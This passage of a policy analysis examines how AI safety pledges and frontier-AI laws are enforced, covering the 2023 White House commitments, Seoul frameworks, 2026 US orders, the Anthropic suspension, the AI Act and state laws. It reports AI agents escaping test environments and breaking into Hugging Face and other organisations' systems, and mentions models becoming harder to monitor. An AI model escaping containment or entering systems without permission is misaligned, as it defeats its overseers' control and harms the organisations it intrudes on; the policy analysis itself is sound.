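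The restructuring is unlikely to be undone. Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he could still object if it had misled him. But Microsoft and other investors hold shares in the new company, and a court would hesitate to unwind a deal that so many outsiders relied on. The European Commission has more leverage after it accepts a company's commitments, because it can fine the company for breaking them.

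OpenAI may still need the attorneys general's goodwill. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users. A share sale requires the 21 days' notice to California only if it would change control of the company or weaken the Foundation's special shares. Investors may want the lawsuit settled before they buy, which would give Bonta another chance to bargain, though he could have brought that lawsuit without the memorandum.

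## Pledges without legal force

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises to their states, but no authority has a specific power to enforce the safety pledges that AI developers have made to the White House since 2023. Researchers have already checked what the companies did about the oldest of these pledges.

### The 2023 White House commitments

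In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

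The first version applied only to models more powerful than any already released by any company, so it would not have covered a signatory that stayed behind the leaders. The September version instead applied to new models more powerful than the signatory's own previous best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company received a point for each question if material it had published by the end of 2024 provided enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

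| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got full marks; the eight that did averaged 84% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
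| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Apply AI to society's greatest problems | 35% | No company met the part about helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
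| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three parts |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The paper is inconsistent about the commitment on model weights. Its introduction lists the data company Palantir among those that scored zero, while its tables give Palantir full marks. Either way, it was the lowest-scoring commitment, and at least ten companies scored zero on it.

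A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep security details private. Still, at least one company disclosed something about each part of the commitment to secure model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping anyone steal the weights.

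A point is not proof of good conduct either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for an action even where the company's other practices conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues were stricter with Salesforce, which cited a scheme that paid outsiders to find security flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

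The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company described its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. Sharing non-public information with the government was a more demanding test because it gave companies no obvious commercial benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic met it through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models. The researchers found no comparable evidence from the other 14 companies that had made the same pledge.

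### A deadline in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the White House's, and included France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and South Korea's Samsung and Naver. Each company promised to publish a framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

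The most useful later check is a count by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By March 2025 it had found published frameworks from 12 companies, ten of them among the original 16 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Emirati company G42 and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge. xAI published only a draft that month. It promised a final version within three months but didn't publish it until August.

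This is better evidence than the White House scores that a pledge can change conduct, probably because the Seoul commitments specified a document and a deadline. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check. Each company sets its own threshold, does most of the testing, and can rewrite its framework, as OpenAI decided to do after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The June 2026 order on voluntary review

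President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the companies' 2023 pledges remained in place. On 21 May 2026 he cancelled a signing ceremony for an order of his own because he feared it would slow American companies down, Newsday (2026) reported. He signed the final version on 2 June. It cut the government's review window from a planned 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq.

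The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It works as follows:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
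2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order does not specify what agencies should do if they find something alarming, and it gives them no new power to delay a release.

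The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, already had voluntary testing agreements with major developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting of the results. It also warns that the new scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

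Nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Commentators often describe the order as forbidding mandatory licensing, but it leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, is the main first-hand account. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts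 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern. As the company understood it, someone had shown the government how to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said these flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them without a workaround. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not check either account.

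Commerce relied on export control law in a new way, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm points out that, in its published opinions, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no code was transferred. The firm thinks the security concern has some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

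On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. The same day, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The developer called this a short-term step towards wider release.

That release is the best evidence that the threat made cooperation less voluntary. A developer that had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models would think carefully before refusing a request. Mondaq had predicted that taking part might become "closer to de facto mandatory". But the developer may also have wanted the government's help or agreed that its models were risky. It had told the government about their capabilities before the launch.

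A threat encourages cooperation only if cooperating makes the punishment less likely, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it may not. The company let the US government and others test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and still lost access to its market.

Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $400 million, and its chance of being suspended is 25% if it refuses a review and 5% if it agrees to one. Refusing then costs $80 million more on average. If each month of delay costs $100 million, the developer would accept a review that delays its release by up to about 24 days. If the chance is 25% either way, the developer has no reason to accept any delay because of the threat.

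The risk of favouritism could weaken the incentive further. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned before the suspension that the NSA's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the review against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the Commerce letter prompted similar speculation because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. There is no public proof of that motive, but if developers believe that political favour matters more than safety, they will work to win it.

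Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process that is based on technical facts and written into law by Congress.

### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later official lists include xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in its place. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

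The accord followed several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their tests. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
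- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This design is clearer than the 2023 list because each layer assigns a job to a specific group. It also applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, whereas the 2023 commitments asked some companies that barely developed models to protect model weights. But the auditors' reports go to the board, and as Mascellino describes the accord, the public would not see them. Wang and colleagues had recommended public verification after finding that outsiders could learn little about the earlier pledges.

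The accord creates no legal duties, so it gives a regulator no grounds to take a developer to court, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A moral obligation may still influence executives who care about their reputations.

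The administration still has other ways to apply pressure. In October its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies had reason to take the warning seriously after what had happened to Anthropic in June.

### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on five dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

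| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team is new or an existing one with a new name, if the company gives details |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | The auditor's name, if published |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
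| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance | Whether it met, if the company announces it |

No deadline has passed yet, so there is no evidence of compliance. The dates should help, judging by how many companies published frameworks when the Seoul deadline arrived. But the companies could meet all five and still change very little. They have no deadline for completing an audit, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting. The White House also has not defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

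Some companies will also start with much of the structure in place. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee, although it belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the company's. An outsider would need to know what each company had in September before attributing any change to the accord.

The auditors may face the same problem as the assessors under the FTC's privacy orders, who often relied on what managers told them. The FTC eventually gained the right to approve those assessors, but no authority is known to have a similar right over the accord's auditors.

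### How a pledge can gain legal force

A company that reassures customers with a pledge and then breaks it takes a legal risk. The FTC can treat a misleading public promise as deception, though for a first offence it would usually obtain an order rather than a fine. It has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do, including DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites these cases as a sign that existing consumer law applies to AI. States can bring similar claims, and California is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly misleading the public about its precautions.

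Deception law is easiest to apply to precise promises. A court could easily decide whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had broken its 2023 promise to work on "advancing privacy". This gives company lawyers a reason to keep the next pledge vague. Duball reports that when Trump was asked who would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

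Investors can also hold a developer to some of its statements. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable if its prospectus contains a false statement that matters to buyers. If a developer told investors that an outside auditor had approved its safety controls when none had, they could sue once the truth came out and the shares fell. Warnings about risk, however, mostly protect the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who had read that could hardly complain later of not knowing about the danger. Securities law also compensates shareholders for their losses, but not other people a model harms.

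A customer can write a pledge into a contract, so that breaking it is grounds for ending the deal or claiming damages. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) traces how a voluntary cybersecurity framework gained force in a similar way after the US government published it in 2014. Officials rewrote the yearly security audits of federal agencies to match the framework. In 2017 Trump ordered the agencies to use it, and agencies that used it poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. It then spread to private suppliers through government contracts. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, gave companies that followed it or similar standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

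The government could do the same with the accord by buying models only from developers that have completed an outside audit. This would give it leverage without a new law, at least over companies that want its business. A supplier that knowingly and falsely claimed compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The main weakness is that the government may want a model badly enough to waive the condition.

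A pledge can also influence courts indirectly. If most developers hire outside auditors, a judge deciding whether another developer was negligent may ask why it did not. BBB National Programs notes that voluntary standards often become reference points for reasonable conduct. The organization runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has a stake in this claim, but the point is familiar in American law.

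Legislation is the most direct way to give a pledge legal force. The EU's code of practice is tied to binding duties in its AI Act, and the accord says its measures may eventually belong in laws or regulations. But Liu also describes a pledge that never became law, the voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights that President Obama set out in 2012 and promised to work with Congress to enact. His administration published a draft bill in 2015, but companies attacked it as a burden, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it.

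### Should governments start with pledges?

The signatories' best argument is that pledges can be made faster than laws. The companies signed the accord about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, whereas a bill to require risk reviews of some AI systems, first introduced in 2024, has never had a floor vote in Congress. Pledges also let companies and officials find out which controls work before a legislature writes them into law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord a start.

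Trump added that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. This argument is less persuasive, since government testers in the US and Britain had examined Fable before its release. The accord also depends on outside auditors being able to do much the same.

Critics reply that pledges do not change companies' incentives. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. In his view, that race drives companies to make unsafe decisions that harm the public. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments, and had the highest score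 in Wang and colleagues' study.

Pledges can also reduce the pressure for a law by making the problem look under control. Amodei stressed that the accord was only a beginning. But Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, and the president still opposed legislation. The 2023 signatories promised to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, but more than three years later Congress has not passed any.

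## Fines and binding commitments in laws written for frontier AI

The EU, California and New York have passed laws written for frontier AI, but Congress has not. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under the AI Act to fine developers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. No authority is known to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws, so the evidence comes from their wording, the Commission's first inquiries and what companies did in advance.

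### How a case runs under the AI Act

The AI Act places two layers of duties on developers, which it calls providers. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. All these duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

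A case normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies have to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for silence. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Commission can also fine a company for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission does not have to prove any other violation first. That could matter with a company like OpenAI, which California accuses of answering subpoenas with little more than public material.

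If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can also trigger an evaluation (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The procedural rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow the Commission to ask for the model's weights, its source code and as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. Under the early FTC orders, by contrast, companies hired and paid their own assessors.

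Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the company comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

Before requesting anything, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph notes that these closely resemble commitments in EU competition law. Competition law requires the Commission to publish the offer and invite comments, but neither Article 93 nor the procedural regulation does. Such comments led both Microsoft and Google to improve their offers in competition cases. Some secrecy may be justified for AI,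 since a published description of a model's defences could help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from pointing out a weak commitment before it becomes binding.

As a last step, the Commission can use Article 101 to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request properly, refused access to a model, or did not carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) on the law firm site WSGR Data Advisor. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

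Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from when it ended. Each formal step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. An invitation to a structured dialogue counts as a formal step, so a company gains little by prolonging the talks.

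### How promises affect the size of a fine

When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must take into account commitments made under Article 93 and commitments in a code of practice.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By signing the safety chapter, developers of systemic-risk models agree to write a risk management framework, report to the AI Office on each new model, and report incidents by set deadlines. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days after the company learns that its model was involved. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies.

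The Act does not specify whether such promises should lower or raise a fine. Presumably a company that mostly kept its promise would pay less, while one that broke it would be unlikely to get a reduction. Having signed the code would also make it harder for the second company to claim that it did not know what was expected.

No case has been decided, so developers can only guess how much signing would reduce a fine, but the reduction is probably a weak reason to sign. Suppose signing would cut a $400 million fine by a fifth, or $80 million. If the company has a 25% chance of paying the fine four years from now, that saving is worth about $14 million today at a 10% discount rate. Lighter supervision may be worth more. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive "increased trust", while other companies can expect more, and more detailed, requests for information, according to Christoph.

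### Stopping a model early

In Article 5(3) of its procedural regulation, the Commission added interim measures, which Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act do not mention. It can use them before it opens proceedings for a fine, but only if there is an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It can then keep a model off the EU market.

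On paper, this test is easier to meet than the one the Commission faced against Meta over WhatsApp, where the threatened harm to competition had to be irreparable as well as serious. This tool also has the most support from bargaining theory, because it puts the whole gain from a release at risk.

The Commission has never used its power to order interim measures, and a developer would have good grounds to challenge it. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the AI Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. A company could argue that banning a product, even temporarily, is more than a detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim order only lets it do so earlier. The Commission may also be unable to fine a company for ignoring an interim order, since Article 101 does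 not mention such orders. And because the regulation says the Commission may order interim measures "before opening proceedings", a company might claim that the power lapses once proceedings begin.

### Breaking a binding commitment

Under Article 6(2) of the regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if a developer breaks a binding commitment, for example by connecting a dangerous model to the internet after committing to test such models only on an isolated network. It can also reopen a case if the measures it requested do not work, if it relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground is useful for AI because a commitment designed for this year's model may be inadequate once the developer has made the model much more capable.

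Reopening a case does not punish anyone, though. It puts the Commission roughly back where it was before the company made its promise.

It is doubtful whether the Commission can fine the breach itself. The closest ground in Article 101 is failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93". The Commission could argue that a commitment becomes such a measure once a decision makes it binding. Article 6(2) of its own regulation gives this reading a little support, because it refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", and Article 93(3) deals only with commitments.

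The opposite reading, that breaking a commitment is not itself punishable, seems stronger. Article 6(2) lists commitments, which a company offers, separately from measures, which the Commission requests. Courts are also reluctant to extend a list of punishable acts. If legislators had wanted to include broken commitments, they could have copied the EU's competition regulation, which explicitly makes them a ground for fines and daily penalties. That is why the Commission could fine Microsoft so quickly over the missing browser screen.

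The Commission has safer but slower routes to a fine under the AI Act. It could prove that connecting the model to the internet also broke the duty to reduce risks under Article 55, which means arguing the substance of the case after all. Or it could request the isolated network as a formal measure and fine the company if it still refused. Daily penalties are also uncertain, because the procedural regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits, but neither it nor Article 101 sets a daily rate.

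A developer that signs a commitment under Article 93 may thus risk less by breaking it than Microsoft did. This also weakens the Commission's bargaining position in the dialogue, because a commitment is less valuable to the Commission when the developer risks less by breaking it.

### The first requests

News reports disagree about when the Commission first used its new powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU and so was well placed to know, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August 2026. This fits what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv on 26 August, that the Commission had acted that week. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September. That is when they became general news, as in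 Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and probably not when the Commission sent them.

Accounts of the recipients also differ. According to Euractiv, the often repeated figure of more than 30 companies refers to requests about copyright, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Separate requests about safety went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen asked how they stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

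OpenAI and Anthropic were probably not among the providers that received requests in August. Virkkunen said that month that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. She first named the two companies as recipients in an interview that dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese firms had also received requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. If so, the move from voluntary disclosure to requests roughly followed the enforcement pyramid.

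In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

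### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

These inquiries concern incidents in which models escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. This may be a problem for the Commission, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the exemption covers such tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the question as the first test of the Act's limits.

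The Commission's best reply is in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This reading is plausible, but it is stronger if the company already had models on the EU market and was testing a later version of one of them. OpenAI could also object that its intrusion into Hugging Face became public in July, before the power to fine took effect. Its duties under Article 55 already applied, but a court might reject a fine for conduct that predates the power to impose one.

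If the exemption does cover these tests, the Commission could not punish the escapes, but it could still punish misleading answers to its questions.

### A small office

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. That is about one person for each company that received a request in August. The same people have to read the replies, test models and prepare cases that OpenAI's or Google's lawyers will contest. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

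In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to use every available power, from evaluations to fines, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest largely on companies' own declarations. Reliance on a company's own declarations also let Microsoft's missing browser choice screen go unnoticed, and the problem is worse when the regulator has a small staff.

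### California and New York

The two state laws are narrower than the AI Act. They mainly require large developers to publish their plans for addressing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main target | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, defined in much the same way |
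| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek it | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Main violations | Not publishing a required document, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, not reporting an incident, not following one's own safety framework | Not making required reports, making false statements |
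| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

New York's legislature originally voted for penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the bill. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

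SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published framework, which gives legal force to the kind of document that companies promised in Seoul. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law does not set a minimum standard of safety, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework, just as lawyers have reason to keep pledges vague.

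In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for such models. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is not known to have acted on the complaint. If OpenAI's reading was reasonable, the ambiguity protected it, which could encourage other developers to word their frameworks ambiguously.

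Congress could override the state laws. A discussion draft in the House would block state laws on AI development for three years, Mills reports.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a much tougher bill. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would reach SB 53's maximum penalty in four days. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

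### The penalties against a developer's revenue

OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025. The Commission would base the maximum fine on turnover in the financial year before its decision, so the maximum for a fast-growing company will rise while the case goes on.

| Law | Maximum | Share of $13 billion | Equivalent time at that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 3% of turnover, about $390 million | 3% | 11 days |
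| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.02% | 2 hours |
| Schatz-Warner bill, one violation for a year | About $91 million | 0.7% | 2.6 days |

The difference is even larger for Google. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, its parent company, would exceed €9 billion, while the state maximums stay the same.

The hypothetical developer from the deterrence example loses $100 million for each month it delays a release. Even if it were certain to pay SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, avoiding that penalty would justify a delay of only about seven hours. A state could allege many violations at once, but it would take 390 at the maximum penalty to match the EU maximum for OpenAI.

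The AI Act's 3% fine is a more serious threat, though not an overwhelming one. A 25% chance of paying $390 million in four years has an expected cost of about $67 million today, which would justify a delay of about three weeks. The Commission's power to keep a model off the EU market probably worries developers more. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen reports.

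The money alone would not change the plans of a company this large, but state penalties may still have an effect out of proportion to their size. A finding that a developer lied about catastrophic risk could hurt it with customers, insurers and investors, and help other people sue it.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. By 19 October, Bot Mutiny, which tracks incidents involving AI agents, had listed a lawsuit over the intrusion. California sued on 16 November. No ruling in either case appears to be public.

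California has a law written for frontier AI, SB 53, but Bonta sued under the state's general laws. One likely reason is that SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. An escape that damages only computer systems generally counts only if it involves a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

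The maximum penalty depends heavily on which incidents the law defines as reportable. OpenAI reportedly described about 80 losses of control to Bonta's office. Probably few of them were reportable, but if all had been and OpenAI had failed to report them, SB 53 would allow penalties of up to $80 million, about 200 times the $400,000 estimated under the general laws.

SB 53 has one advantage over the AI Act in a case like this, because it also covers models that developers use internally before or without selling them. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. The summaries are confidential, and no public source shows whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the risk that its agents might escape.

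### What companies changed before any fine

Most of the safety frameworks that large developers now publish are older than these laws, though they may seem to be the laws' most visible result. The leading developers had published theirs, at least in draft, by the Seoul deadline in February 2025. The AI Act's duties began six months later, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Legislators wrote into law what the leading companies were already doing, which made the laws easier to pass but also makes it easy to overstate their effect.

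Some documents clearly exist because of the law. In December 2025, days before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to comply with it. But Anthropic had managed similar risks under its own policy since 2023, so the new framework is much stronger evidence that its paperwork changed than that its testing did. The law did make Anthropic liable to a penalty if it breaks a promise in the framework.

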